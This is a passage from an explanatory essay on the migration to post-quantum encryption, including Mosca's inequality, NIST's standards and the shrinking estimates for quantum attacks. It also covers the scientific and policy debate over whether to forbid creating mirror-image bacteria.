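An opinion would not by itself stop The Metals Company from mining, but pressure on its partners might do more. The company relies on an offshore contractor based in Switzerland and has planned to process its nodules in Japan. Both countries belong to the Authority, and the Convention forbids members from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules.

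## Quantum computers: replacing encryption before the machine that breaks it

Nobody has built a quantum computer big enough to break the encryption that protects the internet, and some scientists think nobody ever will. But spies can copy encrypted messages today and store them for years, then read them if one is built. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (The Hacker News, 2026). By contrast, governments lost little when seabed mining failed to arrive on time, because the mineral nodules stayed on the seabed.

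### Padlocks and prime numbers

In older kinds of encryption, the sender and the receiver need the same secret key, which is awkward for a shop and a customer who have never met. Cryptographers solved this in the 1970s with public-key encryption, in which each user has two keys. The owner shares the public key freely, and anyone can use it to encrypt a message, but only the owner has the private key that decrypts it. Because this method is slow, computers mostly use it to agree on a shared key and then switch to ordinary encryption. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A phone relies on such a signature to confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

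All this depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains a huge number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Multiplying them is quick, but recovering them from the result is extremely slow. For a number of 2,048 binary digits, a common size, the best attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 160 million years. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer system with shorter keys, relies on a different problem that is also easy in one direction and hard in the other.

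In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. It would store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Reading the qubits gives only one result, and usually a useless one, so the common claim that such a machine tries every answer at once is misleading. Shor turned factoring into the problem of finding how often a certain sequence of numbers repeats. The machine handles the whole sequence together so that most wrong answers cancel out, as waves can, and the right ones reinforce each other.

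Quantum computers threaten shared-key encryption much less than public-key encryption. The best quantum attack on AES-128, a standard shared-key cipher, needs about 2⁶⁴ steps, one after another. Even at a millionth of a second each, these steps would take nearly 600,000 years. So engineers mainly have to replace public-key encryption.

### Mosca's inequality

Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that broken cryptography, unlike many software bugs, can't be fixed quickly, because it is built into everything else and a replacement usually takes years to develop. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore argued that people must switch to new encryption before a quantum computer can break what they use now, and earlier still if their data has to stay secret for a long time.

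Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, put the argument as an inequality. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years it takes to replace the encryption, and Z the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. If X + Y is greater than Z, it is already too late to protect everything.

Suppose a bank's records must stay secret for 10 years, the bank needs 8 years to change its systems, and the machine will arrive in 15. Since 10 + 8 is 18, the bank is starting three years too late. Messages it sends in the first five years are safe, because they will no longer need to be secret when the machine arrives. The machine could decrypt messages sent with the old encryption between year 5 and year 8 while they still need to be secret, which for the last of them is until year 18. The result depends heavily on each of the three numbers.

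| Data must stay secret (X) | Migration takes (Y) | Machine arrives in (Z) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 years | 15 years | 3 years late |
| 10 years | 5 years | 15 years | Just in time |
| 2 years | 8 years | 15 years | 5 years to spare |
| 25 years | 8 years | 15 years | 18 years late |
| 10 years | 8 years | 25 years | 7 years to spare |
| 10 years | 8 years | 7 years | 11 years late |

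If data must stay secret for 25 years and a quantum computer that can break its encryption is 15 years away, even an instant migration to new encryption would be too late for messages that somebody has already copied. If the machine arrives before the migration ends, an attacker could also forge signatures on systems still in use. Attackers can't forge these signatures until they have the machine, so for signatures it mainly matters whether the migration finishes before then. Meeting that deadline can still be hard for a satellite or a car whose makers cannot easily change how it checks signatures.

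Nobody knows Z, but the inequality can also be used with probabilities. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* quotes Mosca's April 2015 estimate of a 1 in 7 chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key system by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. An organisation whose X and Y added up to 11 years in 2015 therefore had a 1 in 7 chance of being late, and one with a total of 16 years had an even chance. The year 2026 is nearly over and no one is known to have built such a computer, the outcome Mosca considered more likely.

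### A contest to break the replacements

In August 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, announced that it would move to quantum-resistant methods in the fairly near future. It told organisations that had not yet switched to elliptic-curve cryptography to save their money for the move to quantum-resistant methods. The NSA had promoted elliptic curves for years, so some cryptographers wondered whether it knew something they did not.

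Late in 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for the civilian government, invited anyone to propose replacements. It accepted 69 complete entries, published them and asked the public to try to break them. These "post-quantum" designs run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

Some candidates for the new encryption standards failed surprisingly late. Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, broke its smallest version in February 2022 with an attack that took a weekend on a laptop. In July NIST moved SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, into a further round of study. Weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium used a theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single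 processor core.

These failures count as a success for the contest, because researchers found the flaws before governments and companies depended on the designs. Ord wished Los Alamos had set up a red team to attack its ignition calculation. NIST had something better, because its attackers were outsiders who could make their names by breaking a finalist. But Rainbow and SIKE had survived years of scrutiny before researchers broke them, and the winning designs had passed the same sort of test. Nobody has proved that any public-key system is secure, so the argument for trusting one could be wrong whichever system people choose.

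NIST published its first three standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA is slower and produces larger signatures, but it relies on different mathematics, so it could serve as a backup.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, reports that the company's researchers used its model Claude to weaken HAWK, a newer post-quantum signature design that no production system used. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that such an attack is very easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys.

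### A shrinking machine

Meanwhile, other researchers were working out how big a quantum computer would have to be to break RSA encryption. The usual estimates assume that one in a thousand operations on physical qubits goes wrong, but factoring an RSA number takes billions of operations. Engineers would therefore combine hundreds or thousands of physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit, and this error correction would take up most of the machine.

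Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut the estimate to just under 900,000 without assuming better hardware. He used approximate arithmetic, which needs only about 1,400 logical qubits. Most of these are idle at any moment, and he packed the idle ones more densely, at 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352. The new total consists of about 550,000 physical qubits for idle storage, 177,000 for the active logical qubits and 170,000 for workspace. The attack would need about nine runs of about 12 hours each, so it would be slower than the 2019 design.

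Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions, which other researchers soon did. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes a design called Pinnacle, which uses a more efficient error-correcting code but needs connections between qubits that Gidney's simple grid lacks. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes a special qubit that rarely makes one of the two main types of error.

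Elliptic-curve cryptography is easier to break because its keys are shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fast quantum computer could break a standard 256-bit curve in minutes.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
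| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | – |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

The rows are not strictly comparable because a cat qubit may be harder to make than an ordinary one. The drop from 20 million to under 1 million qubits is the most informative comparison because both estimates assume the same hardware.

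Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, think it is now prudent to stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks. They withheld their own design and released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets others check that the design exists and is as small as claimed without seeing it. Szilard had no such option in 1939, when he could only warn people about the chain reaction or keep quiet. The proof still gives something away, as the Mike test did, because rivals learn that a smaller design is possible.

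### Doubters, costs and deadlines

Sceptics about quantum computers have serious arguments. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov objected that a useful machine would have to control an astronomical number of continuously varying quantities. The mathematician Gil Kalai expects noise to defeat error correction. Google weakened Kalai's case in December 2024 by showing on a 105-qubit chip that enlarging a logical qubit made it more reliable, but a machine that breaks encryption may need about a million qubits. In 2025 the computer scientists Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the published quantum factoring records by matching them with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog, which was possible because the experimenters had picked numbers that were easy to factor.

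Quantum factoring records are little help in predicting when a quantum computer will break encryption. Shor's algorithm needs error correction to factor numbers large enough to matter. Once engineers have a reliable logical qubit, they may get from small numbers to large ones fairly quickly by building more of them, so the public might not get much warning.

In 2024 the White House estimated that migration would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature, which is easy for a laptop to handle but may be difficult for a smart card. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a security executive who expects the greatest difficulty at organisations short of money and staff, including some that run critical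 infrastructure. Money spent on new encryption also can't be used to fix weak passwords and unpatched software, through which most attackers get in. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised most users to improve their general security and take "a measured approach" to migration.

Officials have nevertheless brought their deadlines forward. A 2022 presidential memorandum aimed to finish the American government's move to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed discouraging the use of RSA-2048 and similar systems after 2030 and forbidding it after 2035. Gidney supports those dates, though he does not expect a big enough machine by 2030. He explains, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow", which is close to what Szilard meant by being conservative.

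President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires agencies to use post-quantum methods in their most important systems, for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. It makes sense to do keys first, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption, but they can't forge signatures until then. The order also calls for a rule that would bind many government contractors by the end of 2030. Under a separate timetable, new purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029.

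If the government meets the 2030 deadline, 15 years will have passed since the NSA's first notice, nine of them spent writing the standards. By Mosca's estimate, the machine had a nearly even chance of arriving by 2030. Officials who had waited for a firm date would probably have started too late.

### What the AI companies found

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. Three days later, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models.

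The companies did not name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The joint statement says the findings "do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards", which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

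A separate discovery does affect the new standards, though so far only in theory. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three of them support the security of lattice-based encryption, while the fourth describes a new quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), outside cryptographers found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of the standards, and that older attacks, which are also infeasible in practice, would take less computation.

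The new attack improves on older ones when designers enlarge each building block of a lattice system. ML-KEM and ML-DSA get stronger by adding more blocks of a fixed size, so little of their protection against the older attacks comes from enlarging blocks, where the new attack does best. CIRG's cryptographers expect somebody to improve the attack soon, but do not know whether that will make the real standards easier to break. NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards, while Otto reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

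These findings mean that Z in Mosca's inequality has to be the time until anyone can break the old encryption by any method. A mathematical discovery could shorten that time even if the quantum sceptics are right. People who migrated early because of quantum computers may therefore have protected themselves against such a discovery too. That was partly luck, since the discovery could have weakened the new systems more than the old ones. CIRG recommends continuing the migration, while combining methods that rely on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. In such a hybrid, an attacker has to break both methods to read the message.

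### A defence that needs no one's restraint

Szilard's secrecy plan failed because one laboratory in Paris would not join it, and a ban on hydrogen bombs would have needed Stalin's agreement. A bank that wants post-quantum encryption needs much less cooperation. Its customers' software has to support the new method, but the bank doesn't have to persuade China, Google or anyone else to stop building quantum computers. The unilateralist's curse also matters less, because publishing a better way to break RSA does little harm to people who have stopped using it.

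The date the machine is built also matters less than in the other cases. New encryption protects its users whether that happens in five years or fifty, and if it never happens, they lose some money and computing speed. Researchers could design and test the defence without building the dangerous device, which was impossible for the atomic bomb and is impossible for many other weapons. They also knew exactly what to defend against, because Shor had published the algorithm.

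Nobody can protect messages that spies have already copied, however, and users of some systems can't switch to safer cryptography one at a time. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove who owns its coins, and its users must broadly agree before they can adopt new ones. Babbush and colleagues estimate that more than 1.7 million bitcoins are secured by an old type of lock that exposes the public key. Many owners have lost their private keys or abandoned the coins, so they cannot move them to safety. The community could destroy these coins or leave them for whoever first builds a large enough quantum computer. Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments could also legalise and regulate their recovery, much as they do for sunken treasure.

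## Mirror life: scientists ask that an organism never be made

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody ever make a bacterium from mirror-image molecules. No laboratory can do it yet, but some of the signers had long hoped to. A bank can protect itself against quantum computers by switching to new encryption, whoever builds them, but the scientists saw no comparable defence against mirror bacteria.

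### Left-handed and right-handed life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but no rotation makes one match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness, and Louis Pasteur discovered it in 1847, according to the Institut Pasteur. Living things mostly use one form of each molecule. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars.

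Biological molecules work by fitting together, so their handedness matters, as it does with gloves. An enzyme that cuts up a protein usually can't bind to that protein's mirror image. Chemists already make mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, and some of these could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules can't reproduce, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes them as "not a focus of concern", though perhaps not free of risk.

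A mirror bacterium would be a living cell in which all these molecules were reversed. On its own, it would behave just like its ordinary counterpart. It will exist only if somebody makes it, because existing life evolves in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

### Why it might spread

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the warning published in *Science*, described two dangers. One is that immune systems would not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might respond weakly, or hardly at all, to reversed ones. Most germs also need special adaptations to infect a particular host, but a mirror bacterium might not, so it could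 infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

The other danger is that mirror bacteria would escape the viruses and larger microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group behind the warning, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist the normal viruses. If they also escaped most of the microbes that eat bacteria, they might spread like an invasive species. Those in soil and water would then keep infecting people, animals and crops, which would carry the bacteria to new places.

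A mirror bacterium would have trouble using many nutrients, since most of what living things produce would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and some common bacteria can live on them. Adamala and colleagues concluded that a mirror bacterium could plausibly grow outside the laboratory.

The scientists thought it likely that mirror bacteria would evade many immune defences and many predators, but wrote only that the lack of predators "might" let the bacteria colonise some environments outside a host. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but gave no probability for this. Their argument rests on more than mere possibility, because they described a mechanism and some experiments on mirror proteins support it. The case also does well on Hansson's test of alternative effects, because nobody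 has described an equally large benefit that only a mirror bacterium could bring.

The two dangers are also linked. With most germs, it would be an unlucky coincidence if the immune system and natural predators both failed, but a mirror organism's reversed molecules would weaken both defenses. Multiplying two small probabilities together would therefore understate the risk.

### From ambition to warning

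BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* traces the first warnings about mirror life to 1992, but for three decades nobody examined the danger thoroughly.

In 2018 the National Science Foundation held a workshop to find new goals for synthetic biology, and one of the ideas was to make mirror cells. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, quoted in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, recalled that of the 80 or 90 specialists in the room, "not one of us thought this was a bad idea". They thought it would be an extraordinary achievement. The following year the foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the researchers aimed to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

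Some scientists in the field were already thinking about ethics. Around 2020 two synthetic biologists, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, formed a discussion group that met about four times a year with a philosopher of science and two ethicists. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the group talked about working with the building blocks of mirror life, but had not specifically considered whether anybody should make mirror bacteria until a larger group invited Devaraj and Isaacs to join. The 90 specialists of 2018 had overlooked much the same question. They knew how to build cells, but the danger depended mostly on immunology and ecology.

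The concern that led to the 2024 warning came partly from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT in 2019, and someone there had suggested looking into mirror life. Esvelt had earlier developed the gene drive, a way to spread a genetic change throughout a wild population, and then argued for caution in using it. Ornes describes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* how Esvelt read about immune systems and microbial predators and grew more alarmed. In February 2022 he explained his worry to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, over dinner near Washington. He hoped Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning, but Relman was troubled too.

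The group that eventually formed included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists, biosecurity experts and people who had wanted to make mirror cells. They examined whether anyone could make mirror bacteria and what would happen if they did, and set out their reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages. Most had started out sceptical. Kate Adamala, who is listed first on the *Science* article, had worked towards mirror cells herself. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she explains that the goal no longer depended on breakthroughs that might never come.

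Adamala and Glass's warning is somewhat more credible because they argued against their own project, giving up the money and reputation they could have gained from mirror cells. Lord Montagu, by contrast, had a stake in motor cars when he opposed drastic rules for them, and Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb. But scientists who change their minds together can still share a mistake, and most of the 38 relied on colleagues for the parts outside their own field.

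### What the 38 asked for

Adamala and colleagues wanted a ban on research intended to create mirror bacteria, even bacteria with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They asked funders to announce that they would not pay for such research. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell, and suggested monitoring sales of some of the materials.

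This was much stricter than what biologists had agreed at Asilomar in 1975, when they allowed most experiments to resume if they used both secure rooms and weakened bacteria. In the earlier example, only one bacterium in a billion got past both barriers. But a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about a thousand would escape and survive. That might be tolerable with a harmless gut bacterium, but not with an organism that could multiply indefinitely once outside.

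Adamala and colleagues also considered deliberate misuse, which the biologists of 1975 had left out. They argued that weakening a mirror bacterium would not prevent misuse, because making a version without the safeguards would be much easier than making the first one. They also did not expect medicines to be enough, because even if doctors found antibiotics that worked on patients, nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

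They published all this openly, at least ten years before they thought anyone could act on it. Szilard had tried to keep fission papers secret in 1939, when laboratories could already repeat the experiments. Early disclosure is safer because nobody can use the idea yet. A speaker at a Stanford event made this point, saying that the warning would not inspire anyone to make the organism "by next week", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Health Policy Forum*. The warning might still give somebody the idea, but published grants had already described the goal. Silence would also have left well-meaning scientists to continue their work. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that the scientists behind the technical report expected ordinary research to lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns.

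### The response since

In February 2025, scientists, funders and policymakers discussed mirror life at a meeting at Asilomar. Nearly 100 of them signed a statement that nobody should create it unless later research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. Two of the original 38 described the agreement in Think Global Health and wrote that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

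That June the Institut Pasteur held the first international conference on the subject, and in September scientists met at the University of Manchester to consider which research to restrict. The organisers planned another meeting in Singapore. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety also reviewed the 2024 analysis that year and supported its key findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. The committee's review matters more than additional signatures would because it was the closest thing to an outside check on the analysis.

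The American National Academies held a two-day workshop at the end of September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to continue the discussion. Eleven of the 38 authors advise the fund. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what the speakers said but gives no agreed conclusion. Several speakers thought scientists still lacked important evidence about the threat, and one thought it was too early to choose ways of reducing the risk.

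Alta Charo, a law professor, told the workshop that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee was already calling for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, at least in a draft report. Charo added that nobody could enforce the moratorium. The WHO answered common questions about mirror life in February 2026, and on 9 March the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the secretary-general, published a brief, *Mirror Life*. The board wanted a global forum to define red lines well before anyone could cross them.

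The statements, reviews and recommendations issued so far do not bind any laboratory. In July 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, advised officials to start on legislation and treaties straight away because both take so long.

Funders could act sooner because they don't need a new law to refuse a grant, and refusal would matter because the work would be expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues wanted as many public and private funders as possible to commit to refusing, since a researcher turned down by one could look for another. The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA worked partly because the agency paid for much of the research. Charo warned that this kind of influence weakens as the government pays for a smaller share.

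### Ten years, or thirty

In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which RAND published on 17 November, Glickstein (2026) estimates that mirror life is probably ten to 30 years away. Adamala and colleagues had written "at least a decade", and the WHO and the UN board use the same figure. Cuéllar and colleagues also expect it to take more than ten years, but think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten that.

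These estimates agree partly because they are not independent. Relman signed the 2024 warning and co-wrote the Carnegie article. Matthew Nicotra also signed the warning and worked on both RAND publications. The WHO took much of its account from the *Science* article. The five organisations that say "a decade" may therefore be repeating one careful judgement. The lower end of the range has also stayed at ten years since 2024, though nearly two years have passed, which suggests it is more a round number than a precise forecast.

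George Church, a Harvard geneticist who also signed the warning, is more worried about someone starting the work. According to Noema, he thinks a sufficiently mischievous person could already do so using published research. That person would still be a long way from finishing, because nobody has yet built even an ordinary living bacterium entirely from nonliving parts.

Governments may learn more from the cost of making a mirror organism than from the predicted date. The project that Cuéllar and colleagues imagine would cost at least 125 times as much as the two American grants of 2019. For now, most terrorist groups and nearly all university laboratories could not afford it, and it would be hard to hide from a funder. But the UN board expects continued progress to make the work cheaper and simpler, which would let more people attempt it.

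### Doubts about the danger

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence for immune evasion is weak. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs that evolve naturally or jump from animals to people.

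Immunologists discussed the evidence in April 2026, at a session sponsored by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. In *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, Stamper (2026) found that published studies mostly reported weak antibody responses to mirror proteins, or none. Many of the studies are old, and ordinary amino acids may have contaminated the samples. Contamination would help explain some of the responses Perrin has in mind, but these problems also mean that neither side has very good data. In *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, Sweere (2026) noted that some of the body's faster, less specific defences might still work, though nobody knows how well. Infections might resemble those of people born with severe immune deficiencies. This would be terrible, but such people do have partial defences, and doctors can sometimes help them.

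The ecological argument has gaps too. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that some single-celled predator could probably start eating mirror bacteria, since certain species will swallow almost anything. But the predator might not be able to digest them, and might stop eating them if it got no nourishment. Biologists could investigate this with harmless mirror molecules. Participants also heard that nature is less strictly one-handed than textbooks suggest. For example, the National Academies report that the cell walls of ordinary bacteria contain some right-handed amino acids.

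Perrin's point about antibiotics is stronger for people than for other species. The WHO agrees that a few existing drugs might work and that chemists could probably develop more, but it thinks that producing and distributing them in time would be very hard and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. Even if most patients recovered, it would still be a catastrophe if crops and wild animals kept dying.

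Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* reports that Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, supports a moratorium on creating mirror life. He is not convinced that it would end all life on Earth, because biology nearly always turns out to be more complicated than people expect. His view seems about right. Someone could be 90 per cent sure that the alarm rests on a mistaken argument and still not want anyone to find out by making the organism.

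Biologists eventually tested the fears about recombinant DNA by feeding altered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory. They can't test the fears about mirror life this way without first making a mirror bacterium, which Adamala and colleagues want to avoid even for research on defences. Smaller experiments can still narrow the disagreement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The results could be reassuring, but they would concern only parts of an organism.

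### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about how much of the work leading towards one should also stop. The table compares the 2024 recommendations with the main disputes.

| Kind of work | What Adamala and colleagues recommended | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mirror molecules for medicine and research | No new restrictions | Very little |
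| Artificial cells of ordinary handedness | Much of it should continue | Whether some results would make mirror cells too easy |
| A mirror ribosome | Not mentioned in the *Science* article | Whether it should be a red line |
| A complete mirror genome or set of proteins | Prevent it | How to define and enforce the limit |
| A mirror bacterium | Do not permit it, with or without safeguards | Almost nothing |

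Devaraj and colleagues agree with the ban but think the *Science* article was too vague about which research leading up to a mirror organism should be allowed. It could be read as allowing all preparatory work until the last step was nearly trivial, or as ruling out any research that could someday help, which would include most of biochemistry. They propose barriers at which scientists would stop and the public could reconsider the benefits and risks before anyone went further.

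They think a barrier works if everybody can tell when somebody has crossed it and it marks a difference people care about. Their model is the line between changing genes in a patient's body and changing genes that children will inherit. A rule that allowed gene editing only for "serious" disease would be much weaker, because people disagree about what is serious.

The comparison with editing inherited genes is less encouraging than they suggest. In China, He Jiankui implanted gene-edited embryos in women and went to prison for it. The limit was clear enough for other scientists to recognise that he had violated it, but it didn't stop him. Society can survive one such violation but might not survive one release of a mirror bacterium. For that reason Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, argues against setting the limit just before the final bad outcome. Oehm also helped found a company that works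 on mirror proteins, so he has a practical interest in keeping a fairly wide range of work permitted.

Making a mirror ribosome is the most popular candidate for the step to forbid. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and no cell can live without them. Nobody has made a mirror ribosome, and it would be obvious if somebody did. Devaraj and colleagues think it could serve as the forbidden step for now. Banning an earlier step, building an ordinary ribosome from scratch, would also block useful research that involves no mirror molecules. Later steps come too close to a living cell, and by then companies might have invested heavily in going further.

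Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou is the best-known opponent of broad limits. *The story of mirror life* (2025) recounts that in 2016 Zhu and colleagues made a strand of mirror DNA that a mirror enzyme could copy. He argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that a mirror organism was far beyond present science, because making one would require building thousands of complicated parts and getting them to work together. Stephen Turner's *Mirror Life* (2025) quotes the argument that a mirror ribosome "would probably drastically accelerate pharmaceutical discovery". Zhu compared a halt now to banning genetic engineering before anybody had used it to make insulin.

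Zhu would lose more than most people from a ban on mirror ribosomes, but also knows better than most how hard the work is. His insulin example doesn't quite fit, because biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and were still able to produce insulin later. They also needed altered bacteria to make it, whereas mirror drugs need only mirror molecules. His argument is much stronger against a limit on ribosomes, because mirror ribosomes would have real benefits and nobody knows how far a ribosome is from an organism. Some participants in the National Academies workshop thought that large obstacles might remain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but told BBC Science Focus that he could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell, a promise that would be difficult to police.

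Turner favours "adaptive governance", in which scientists continue while regulators watch closely and add safeguards as needed. Kalra and colleagues reply that this offers little protection, because there may be few reliable warning signs and it might be too late to contain the first mirror organism once it is made. They seem right about the last step but too pessimistic about the earlier ones. A working mirror ribosome would be a warning sign, if its makers disclosed it. Devaraj's barriers are a form of adaptive governance with the stopping points chosen in advance.

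Charo added two lessons from earlier attempts to restrict biology. Some bans on human cloning in the 1990s defined cloning so badly that they also covered ordinary laboratory work. The organisers of a 2015 summit on gene editing proposed waiting for a "societal consensus" but never defined it, so their moratorium was in effect a prohibition. The 2024 warning has a similar weakness. The scientists who wrote it would reconsider if they saw "compelling evidence", but they did not specify which experiments would be enough.

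### Prevention or nonproliferation

Cuéllar and colleagues compare mirror life with the atomic bomb. In January 1946, after Hiroshima, governments asked the United Nations to deal with atomic energy. By then one country already had the weapon and others wanted it. Treaties later slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. They argue that governments could agree on mirror life before anyone has anything to give up. They also think agreement should be easier because a mirror bacterium would have little use, while bombs gave their owners a military advantage.

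The claim about usefulness holds up fairly well for the bacterium itself. Its clearest use would be making mirror drugs, and chemists can already make mirror molecules without it. The WHO largely agrees, though it says only that better chemical methods "could" meet the need. If those methods stayed expensive while demand for mirror drugs grew, a company might see a larger benefit than the Carnegie authors do. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it contained.

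The claim is much weaker for the mirror ribosome and other enabling technologies, which have uses of their own. Little would be lost by banning only mirror bacteria, but a ban that starts there may not be safe enough, and a safer one would block more useful research. Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that the red lines are still unclear and that scientists may defend their own research. Their argument that little would be lost by acting therefore depends partly on where the red lines are drawn, which nobody has decided yet.

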